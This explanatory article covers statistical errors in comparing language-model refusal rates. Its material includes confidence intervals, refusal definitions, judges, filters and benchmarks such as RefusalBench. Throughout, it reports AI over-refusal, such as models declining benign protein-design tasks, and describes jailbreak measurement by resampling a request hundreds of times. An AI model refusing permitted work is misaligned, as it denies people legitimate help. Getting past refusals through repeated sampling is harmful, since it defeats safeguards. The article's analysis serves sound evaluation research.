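# Statistical errors in comparing refusal rates across language models, languages and prompt templates

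## What is a refusal rate, and why are refusal rates compared?

A refusal rate is the share of a language model's responses to a fixed set of prompts that a judge labels as refusals. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take a piece of text, the prompt, and write a reply. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to answer the rest. A high refusal rate is therefore good on harmful prompts but bad on harmless ones, where researchers call it over-refusal. Safety audits often publish both rates for several models, and many rank the models, or the prompt languages, by these rates.

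### How an audit arrives at the figure

The auditor starts with a set of requests, called items, and may send each item to the model several times, in several languages or in several wordings. The auditor puts each item in a prompt template, which is wording that stays the same from item to item. The template may include a system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user types anything. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on the first attempt and answer it on the second. A judge then labels each response. The judge is often another language model, but it can be a simple rule that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that". The auditor counts each refusal as 1 and every other response as 0, and the refusal rate is the average. Auditors disagree about what should count as a refusal, and judges mislabel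 some responses.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) followed all of these steps in *RefusalBench*, testing 19 models in May 2026. Their 141 protein-design prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same but the target protein changes, from a harmless human protein to one that belongs to a dangerous organism or is itself a toxin. Every model received the same short system prompt and answered each prompt five times, giving 705 responses per model. Three other language models (two for one model added late) then labelled each response. The researchers chose these judges so that none would label responses from its own company's models. They used the most common label, or the strictest if all three judges disagreed. The resulting refusal rates ranged from 0.1%, or one refusal in 705 responses, to 94.6%.

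### Who compares refusal rates

Developers compare refusal rates to decide how tight a safeguard should be. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because the safeguard was stopping too many legitimate requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Weidener and colleagues observe that developers now also compete openly on low over-refusal, advertising successive model generations as refusing less.

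Customers have a more practical reason to compare refusal rates. Laboratories have begun to let a language model run a chain of scientific software tools, and one refusal can stop the whole job. If a model refused 5% of steps, and the refusals were independent, it would finish only about 60% of ten-step jobs. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind in which three of six leading models refused every task. Firms that test models for such customers do not all count refusals the same way. When a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model can answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as part of the result. Its competitor Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

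Academic auditors mostly want to know whether models treat topics or people differently. *RefusalBench* builds on several such audits: XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones; OR-Bench, which extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models; and a study by Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese more often than models from elsewhere. Governments also test models. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it is in the material on alignment rather than the chapter on harmful requests. For such an institute, a refusal rate is one piece of evidence about whether a model's safeguards work.

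All of these readers use the rate to predict what a model will do with requests the auditor never sent, which requires statistical inference.

### The statistics, with one example

Suppose an auditor sends 200 harmful prompts to a model, once each, and the judge labels 170 of the responses as refusals. The refusal rate is 170/200, or 85%. The prompts are a sample from a population, which is all the requests of that kind that people might make. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a vast, unseen set of questions. The model's refusal rate over the whole population is the estimand, the quantity the auditor wants to estimate.

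The measured 85% can miss the estimand through chance error. Another 200 prompts from the same population might have produced 166 refusals, or 175. Such errors fall on both sides and shrink as the sample grows. The standard error expresses their typical size. For a simple yes-or-no score, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

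A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, here from 80.1% to 89.9%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the population's rate.

Systematic error shifts the result in the same direction every time, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Suppose the auditor's prompts are blunter than people's real requests, and the model would refuse only 82% of the real ones. With 200 prompts, the confidence interval is wide enough to include 82%. With 20,000 equally blunt prompts and the same measured rate of 85%, the interval narrows to between 84.5% and 85.5%, which excludes the true rate. The standard error doesn't account for systematic error, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

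If a second model refuses 156 of another 200 prompts from the same population, its refusal rate is 78%, 7 points lower than the first model's. To test whether the first model really refuses more, the auditor usually starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that both models would refuse the same share of the population. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. The auditor squares the two standard errors (2.5 and 2.9 points), adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points for the difference. The 7-point gap is 1.8 times that, so the p-value is about 0.07.

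By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. The two models may still differ, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 14.6 percentage points, which is consistent with both no difference and a large one. The p-value of 0.07 is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as a 7% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

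### What developers publish

Most public refusal figures for leading models come from system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has two main measures. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gave no help towards the harm. It is broader than a refusal rate because it also counts tactful redirections. The over-refusal rate is measured on harmless prompts. Both prompt sets cover 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic ran each test twice, once through the API (the direct interface for programmers) without a system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

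| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |
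| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not on claude.ai | 0.03% (± 0.02) | not on claude.ai |

These figures pool the seven languages, and Anthropic gives no separate rates for individual languages alongside them. Pooling can hide large differences between languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, rates of 97% in six languages and about 81% in the seventh would also average 94.67%.

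Almost every figure has a margin, which many tests lack, but Anthropic does not define the ± sign next to the tables. It could be one standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. Fable 5.1 is 1.67 points below Opus 5 on the API. If the two results are treated as independent and the margins are half-widths, that gap is more than four standard errors, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the margins are standard errors, the gap is 2.2 of them, with a p-value near 0.03. The margin for Fable 5.1 is also over four times as wide as the one for Opus 5. Under the simple formula, that would mean roughly a fifteenth as many responses, but the table does not give the number of prompts, which Miller recommends printing beside every score.

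Anthropic has since published two more cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports in its summary that the harmless response rate is slightly lower than that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, and that over-refusal is rare. Claude Fable 5.2 and its card followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

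OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) gives most prominence to a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. It shows over-refusal in a chart that plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports refusal rates in the strict sense, with 95% confidence intervals, for tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI also tested at least one result for significance, a drop on image prompts about hate, and found that the drop was not significant. OpenAI is less careful in a text on the model's safeguards. It puts Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks at 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a sentence that gives neither an interval nor the number of prompts.

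Chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap of 32.5 points, even with only 200 prompts per model. Systematic error is a more serious worry in tests of this type. OpenAI says in the card that it expected its older models to have lower refusal rates on the fixed set of jailbreaks, because attacking programs had generated those prompts to defeat earlier models. The newer model may well be more robust, but a test built on its predecessors' weaknesses will tend to exaggerate the difference. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across system cards, since policies, graders and data sets change between them. For the same reason, Anthropic's 94.67% can't be ranked against a safe completion rate from OpenAI, because the two companies used different prompts, graders and definitions of success.

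### From prompt to published ranking

Error can enter at every step on the way from a prompt to a ranking.

1. Choosing the items. A small set leaves much to chance, and a set unlike the population brings systematic error. OpenAI built its main benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.
2. Translating them. A translated request may be vaguer or blunter than the original, or may no longer ask for the same thing.
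3. Adding the template. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless response rate of the five models that Anthropic compared. With the claude.ai prompt it came second of four.
4. Running the model. The thing under test may be a bare model or a product with extra filters. Anthropic switched its production safeguards off for these tests, so its over-refusal rates leave out whatever those safeguards would have blocked.
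5. Sampling a response. A second attempt might have gone the other way. Some responses are also unclear, such as gibberish or text in the wrong language, and the auditor has to put them somewhere.
6. Labelling it. The judge can misread a response, or never see the refusal at all. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the switch to the substitute model showed up in a separate log and not in the response.
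7. Averaging. A pooled rate can conceal one bad language or topic. Five responses to one prompt also carry less information than single responses to five prompts, and an auditor who ignores this will usually get an interval that is too narrow.
8. Comparing and ranking. With enough models and languages, some gaps will look significant by luck. A ranking also turns any gap into a difference of place, however small. Anthropic prints the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best. For harmless responses on claude.ai those two scores are 99.54% and 99.53%, and the margin on each is at least seven times the gap between them.

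## When do two refusal rates measure the same thing?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing two rates. The estimands must be comparable, so that a difference between them would mean something, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own estimand. A larger sample makes a refusal rate more precise, but it doesn't make two rates comparable. In the paper's analogy, a clinical trial compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would make the result more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

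The researchers write about the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak gets a model to comply. If every response is either a refusal or an answer, that share is 100% minus the refusal rate, so their argument also applies to refusal rates.

How much has to match depends on the claim. Suppose jailbreak T succeeds on 65% of the requests in a test and jailbreak C on 40%. The claim that T succeeded more often in this test is descriptive and undisputed. The claim that T would also do better on other requests is inferential, and it needs a sample that represents those requests. The claim that T is the superior attack, or that a model with a high refusal rate is safer, is evaluative. It also needs a reason to think that the estimand reflects superiority or safety.

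A poor choice of prompts can make a refusal rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had used to test for political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be harmless. A model that answers most of these prompts gets a poor score, even though at most one of its answers would clearly break the policy. Topics are hard to compare for a similar reason. If a model refuses 90% of prompts about crime and 60% of prompts about adult content, the difference may arise because the crime prompts are more blatant. The comparison becomes meaningful if both sets come from real user traffic, because the rates then describe how often the model refuses each topic in use.

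### One try or many

Jailbreak researchers often send a request many times and count it as a success if any response complies. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the probability that it answers at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests against one Llama 2 model, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. They drew 392 responses per request for their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising one, but drew only one response per request for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models, varying how much randomness the models used in picking words. With one response per request, the success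 rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. The extra randomness left the average chance of success about the same, but it gave many requests a small chance where they had practically none, which was enough to make a success likely over 49 tries.

The same thing can reverse a ranking of models by refusal rate. Suppose we send each of 100 harmful items to two models five times. Model A always refuses 70 of the items and refuses each of the other 30 with probability 0.9 per try. Model B always refuses 92 and always answers the other eight.

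| What the auditor counts | Model A (expected) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as a share of all responses | 97% | 92% |
| Items with at least three refusals in five tries | 99.7% | 92% |
| Items with five refusals in five tries | 87.7% | 92% |

An auditor concerned about users who ask once would prefer A, but one concerned about a persistent attacker would prefer B, at least if the attacker gives up after five tries.

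In an extreme example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording, with no jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate was 0%. With 100, it was 50% if a language model judged the responses and 100% if the only requirement was that at least one response contained no stock refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% overstates how often the model gave harmful help. Taking more responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In another test, one jailbreak's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than another's when the first was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both were allowed up to five, the first jailbreak's rate was 50 points lower. The researchers had also rearranged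 the search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

Repeated attempts inflate scores on harmless tasks too. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that scores on a test of software agents rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, rather than being scored on a single attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, recommends that auditors fix the number of attempts in advance and report results both per attempt and cumulatively. It also warns that the cumulative rate depends on how similar the attempts are, which the formula above ignores.

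### How RefusalBench was built

Weidener and colleagues designed *RefusalBench* to avoid many of these problems. They gave every model the same prompts equally often and always calculated the refusal rate as a share of responses. They call the three prompts in each group benign (a human protein), borderline (a protein from a dangerous pathogen) and "dual-use" (a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls). The prompts cover eight kinds of task, from predicting a protein's structure to designing an enzyme. One of the eight, writing analysis scripts, is a control for which they expected almost no refusals. They also checked that the prompts' length and technical vocabulary did not reveal the risk level. Timeouts eliminated six responses, which left 13,389.

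The three judges (models from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21) chose among five labels. Over the whole benchmark the labels came out as follows:

- full compliance, 52.8%
- partial compliance, where the response leaves out substantial parts and hedges, 15.8%
- indirect refusal, where the model deflects or answers a narrower question, 1.1%
- direct refusal, 29.1%
- non-responsive, meaning off-topic, cut off or empty for reasons other than safety, 1.3%

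Which responses on this scale count as refusals is a matter of choice, and the paper uses more than one definition. Its methods section defines the headline rate as direct refusals plus non-responsive outputs, which gives 30.4%. The results section uses direct plus indirect refusals, which gives 30.2%. According to a supplementary note, the main test counted all three categories, which gives 31.5%. Adding partial compliance gives the "lenient" rate of 47.3%.

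The three narrower definitions almost agree on average, but not for every model. These are rates on the dual-use prompts, worked out from the published label shares:

| Model | Direct + non-responsive | Direct + indirect | Everything except full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.0% | 17.0% | 83.8% |
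| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 40.9% |

Grok and Gemini gave full help equally often. When they didn't, Grok usually refused outright and Gemini usually gave a partial answer with caveats. Their refusal rates differ by 65 points if the auditor counts partial answers as compliance, but are equal if the auditor counts them as refusals. Weidener and colleagues say that the partial answers ranged from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject.

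They defend their choice by noting that the strict and lenient rankings of the models have a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean identical order. This supports their choice for the benchmark as a whole, but on the dual-use prompts alone, the correlation calculated from the label shares is about 0.90, and DeepSeek R1 moves from last place to eleventh.

The definition mattered even more in a smaller follow-up test with a partly different set of judges. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% when non-responsive outputs counted as refusals and 15.0% when they didn't. One of the new judges had labelled long technical answers as non-responsive. A system prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt appeared to lower the rate to 77.2% under the wide definition but raised it to 31.1% under the narrow one.

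The rule for ties also moves the boundary. In 2% of the responses from 18 of the models, all three judges chose different labels, and the rule assigned the strictest one. Nearly all of these responses received a refusal or non-responsive label, but this doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. Any three different labels out of five must include at least one of the three strictest, so the rule would produce the same result even if one judge had seen full compliance. The effect on the overall rate is small because only 2% of responses are affected.

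### Why the rate and the discrimination index disagree

A model can get a high refusal rate by refusing every prompt. Weidener and colleagues therefore also compute a discrimination index they call Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0.

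The table shows seven of the 19 models, ordered by overall refusal rate. "Controls" are 15 separate prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse.

| Model | Overall | Benign | Dual-use | Controls | Index with dual-use | Index with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
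| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Grok 4.20 ranks first of the 19 models on the index and seventh on the overall rate. The rankings differ because the overall rate is the average of the three risk levels, so each extra point of refusal on benign prompts raises it by a third of a point but lowers the index by a full point. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate on benign prompts was 43.3 points higher than Opus 4.6's, while both versions refused every dual-use prompt. The overall rate rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and the index fell by about two thirds.

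An overall rate also depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor happened to include. *RefusalBench* gives the three risk levels equal weight, which is unlikely to match anyone's actual work. Huang recommends reweighting results to a stated target mix:

reweighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃,

where each r is the refusal rate at one risk level and each w is that level's share of the target. With equal weights, Claude Opus 4.6 refuses more than GPT-5.5, by 75.0% to 65.8%. For a laboratory whose requests are 80% benign, 10% borderline and 10% dual-use, the rates become 45.8% for Opus 4.6 and 60.3% for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts. Both orders are correct for their own mix.

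A weakness of the index is that it treats a refusal of a dual-use prompt as the right answer, although these prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues say that only expert review could show which refusals were warranted. The controls help here because they ask openly for something harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the controls, so it can evidently recognise an obvious danger but usually helps with research on dangerous proteins. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 gave one refusal in 75 responses to the controls. Their low refusal rates on the main benchmark are little evidence of good judgement, since these models refuse almost nothing.

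If the controls replace the dual-use prompts in the index, Grok stays first, but Gemini rises to second and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops from second to fifth. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064, and part of that fall may come from the labelling. For the controls, the researchers replaced the judges with a program that searches the start of each response for strong refusal phrases, so the control version of the index is the difference between two rates measured in different ways. On a sample of 150 responses, the program agreed with the judges 97.3% of the time, and its four errors were all hedged refusals that it missed. GPT-5.4 Mini deflects more often than any other model in the test, so the program may undercount its refusals.

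Even a well-designed pair of prompt sets can produce a negative index. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen", while an agent could find the hazards only by analysing attached data files. An agent that rarely refused the hazardous tasks may therefore have missed the hazards, rather than found them and helped anyway.

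### Responses that never reach the judge

A provider may run a separate filter that blocks some prompts before they reach the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a filter stopped 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%, which is about 7% of the tasks that reached it. Wintermute and colleagues divide both kinds of refusal by all attempts, which suits a customer who wants to know how often a task will fail. For a researcher studying what the model learned in training, 7% is the better figure, although the filter had already removed the prompts that looked most dangerous.

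In *RefusalBench*, a prompt blocked by the provider's safeguards counts as a direct refusal. Every Claude refusal on the controls was such a block, so the 100% scores describe Anthropic's service and not necessarily its models. Anthropic's system cards report over-refusal rates measured without those safeguards, so these rates would have a different estimand from the *RefusalBench* rates for Claude even if the prompts were the same.

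Researchers have no common rule for blocked and empty output:

- In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), a block counts as a refusal.
- In *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, a block counts as a safe response in the main analysis. A second analysis leaves blocked requests out of the denominator.
- In *Harm or Humor* (2026), where models have to classify jokes, a block counts as a verdict of "harmful". Fewer than 1% of samples were affected.
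- In *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), the researchers deleted empty or corrupted outputs and labelled written refusals separately.

Deleting empty outputs is risky because an empty output can be a refusal. In *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, GPT-oss 20B failed to give a usable response in over 90% of cases, most often because it returned nothing. *GMP* attributes this to the model's safety training. Deleting the empty outputs would remove most of those refusals from the data.

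Suppose that model A receives 1,000 prompts, refuses 300, answers 600 and returns 100 blanks, while model B refuses 350 and answers 650. If the auditor drops the blanks, A's refusal rate is 300/900, or 33.3%, which is lower than B's 35%. If the blanks were really refusals, A's rate is 40%, which is higher than B's. Without knowing what the blanks were, the auditor can only say that A's rate lies between 30% and 40%. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of automatic judges, reports worst-case bounds of this sort because judges also refuse. One judge declined to rate a quarter of the items in one task, while another rated them all. The missing ratings were not a random sample, so an average over the remaining items would have been misleading. Unclear responses raise the same problem, and they are more common in languages that a model handles poorly.

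A few refusals can lead researchers to discard a lot of data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a Llama model filled in a personality questionnaire 15 times and refused only 37 of 1,500 items. The researchers discarded any questionnaire with too many unanswered items for a single trait, which removed five of the 15.

Bias audits commonly delete refusals before scoring the remaining text for prejudice, but the refusals can themselves be evidence of prejudice. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about American and North Korean people, many of whom had a history of mental illness. The usual filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In one half of the data, that model had refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the other half, the ratio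 was 1.76. North Korean prompts may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice, but an audit that deletes the refusals can't investigate either explanation.

Putting the refusals back made the comparison worse, because judges that look for prejudice in a text mostly rate a polite refusal as unbiased. The group that the model refused more often therefore gained more "unbiased" responses. With one judge, responses about North Koreans were 2.38 times as likely to be flagged as responses about Americans before the refusals were put back, and 2.03 times as likely afterwards. A dictionary of offensive words showed a larger gap with the refusals included, but only because it listed "can", which matched "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score of the completed answers. Punctuation can also distort the refusal count. Some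 of Llama's refusals contained a curly apostrophe, and a search for "can't" with a straight one missed 20 of them, which cut the refusal ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

### When a plain rate is enough

These objections apply to claims that go beyond the test. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that the observed rates are facts about the responses an auditor collected, and Huang calls the unadjusted score valid for the benchmark's own mix of tasks. Some readers need nothing more. A laboratory choosing a model doesn't need a theory of safety, or to know whether a refusal came from a filter or from training, because a refusal stops its work in either case.

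To interpret a refusal rate, a reader needs to know the date, the access route, the number of tries and what counted as a refusal. A rate for one type of request is also more informative than a rate across many types. On the benign prompts of *RefusalBench*, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Two accurate scores for the same model can also differ widely, as Eisner (2026) shows in *EnigmaForge*, a set of logic puzzles hidden in stories. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. Over all 600, the model scored 0.02 out of 1 for recovering the hidden facts, but on the 14 puzzles it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The low score reflects what a customer can expect from the service, and Eisner treats it as only a lower bound on the model's ability.

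## How much can a refusal rate move by chance alone?

Two audits with the same estimand, template and judge will still usually report different refusal rates. They may have sampled different items from the population, or different responses to the same items. The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) accounts for both sources of variation if the auditor asks each item once. It is misleading when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, or when the auditor asks the same items repeatedly. Both conditions are common in safety audits.

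### Where the standard error comes from

Let p be the probability that the model refuses an item drawn at random from the population. The auditor records a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average is p. A refusal lies 1 − p above this average and any other response lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

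The variances of independent responses add, so the number of refusals in n responses has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The auditor doesn't know p, so the usual formula uses the measured rate, p̂, instead.

With 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a refusal rate of 50%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

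### Rates near 0% and 100%

Replacing p with p̂ makes the formula unreliable when the observed refusal rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 20 items in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true refusal rate of 90% would refuse all 20 items about 12% of the time. The interval can also include impossible rates. Three models in *RefusalBench* each refused one of 75 control trials, for which the usual 95% interval runs from −1.3% to 3.9%.

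The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems by keeping the unknown p in the standard error. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the measured rate, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For one refusal in 75, the limits are 0.2% and 7.2%. If the model refuses everything, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), which is 83.9% for 20 refusals in 20. If it refuses nothing, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). Claude Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate is the only figure in Anthropic's table without a margin. If it came from 1,000 independent prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%.

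Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. They drew true rates at random between 0% and 100%, then generated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the data thousands of times, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely both performed well. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval becomes safe.

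The shortfall is probably worse for refusal rates, because many of them are near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses 99% of the items in the population, a test of 100 items has a 37% chance of recording no failures. When that happens, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true rate, so its real coverage is about 63%.

### Which items, and which responses

A model with an 80% refusal rate might always refuse 80% of the items and never refuse the rest, or it might refuse each item 80% of the time. The standard error with one try per item is the same in both cases, but more tries per item reduce it only in the second.

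Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of chance with the law of total variance. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model refuses item i. The variance of a single response is then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance of pᵢ is item noise, which arises because another set of items would have been easier or harder to refuse. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is response noise, which arises because the model picks its words partly at random. With N items and m responses to each, the variance of the measured refusal rate is

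[variance of pᵢ + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/m] / N.

Repeating each item m times divides only the variance from response noise by m. The extra responses give a more precise estimate of how the model treats these items, but no information about items the auditor left out.

The two invented models from the comparison of five-try scoring rules show the range of possible results. Model A occasionally answered 30 of the 100 items, while Model B treated each item the same way every time. If the 100 items are a random sample, the standard errors in percentage points are:

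| | One response per item | Five responses | Unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Some researchers run a whole test several times and report the spread of the scores as their margin of error. Wang points out that this measures only response noise. Model B would score 92% on every run, so its margin would be zero, which is correct only if the auditor makes no claim beyond those 100 items.

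In tests of mathematics and coding, Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation between responses to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several responses per question therefore made the comparison much more precise. All of this evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and refusals appear to vary less from one response to the next.

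### How often refusals change between tries

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measured this stability directly by varying two settings, temperature and seed. The temperature controls how randomly the model picks words, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

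Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial compliance or compliance. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose responses did not all get the same label:

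| Model | Five tries at temperature 0 | Five tries at temperature 1.0 | All 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

One odd response in 20 is enough to count as a flip, so a flip rate is not the chance that a single response is unrepresentative. The rate also depends on how partial compliance is labeled. Counting it as compliance lowers the rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%.

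Larsen found that a single response, picked at random from the 20 for each prompt, disagreed with the most common label on 7.6% of prompts. This figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone, with a larger Llama model as judge. When the temperature was fixed, the share was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0, measured against the most common label of five responses. These figures are somewhat too low because the response being tested helps decide which label is most common.

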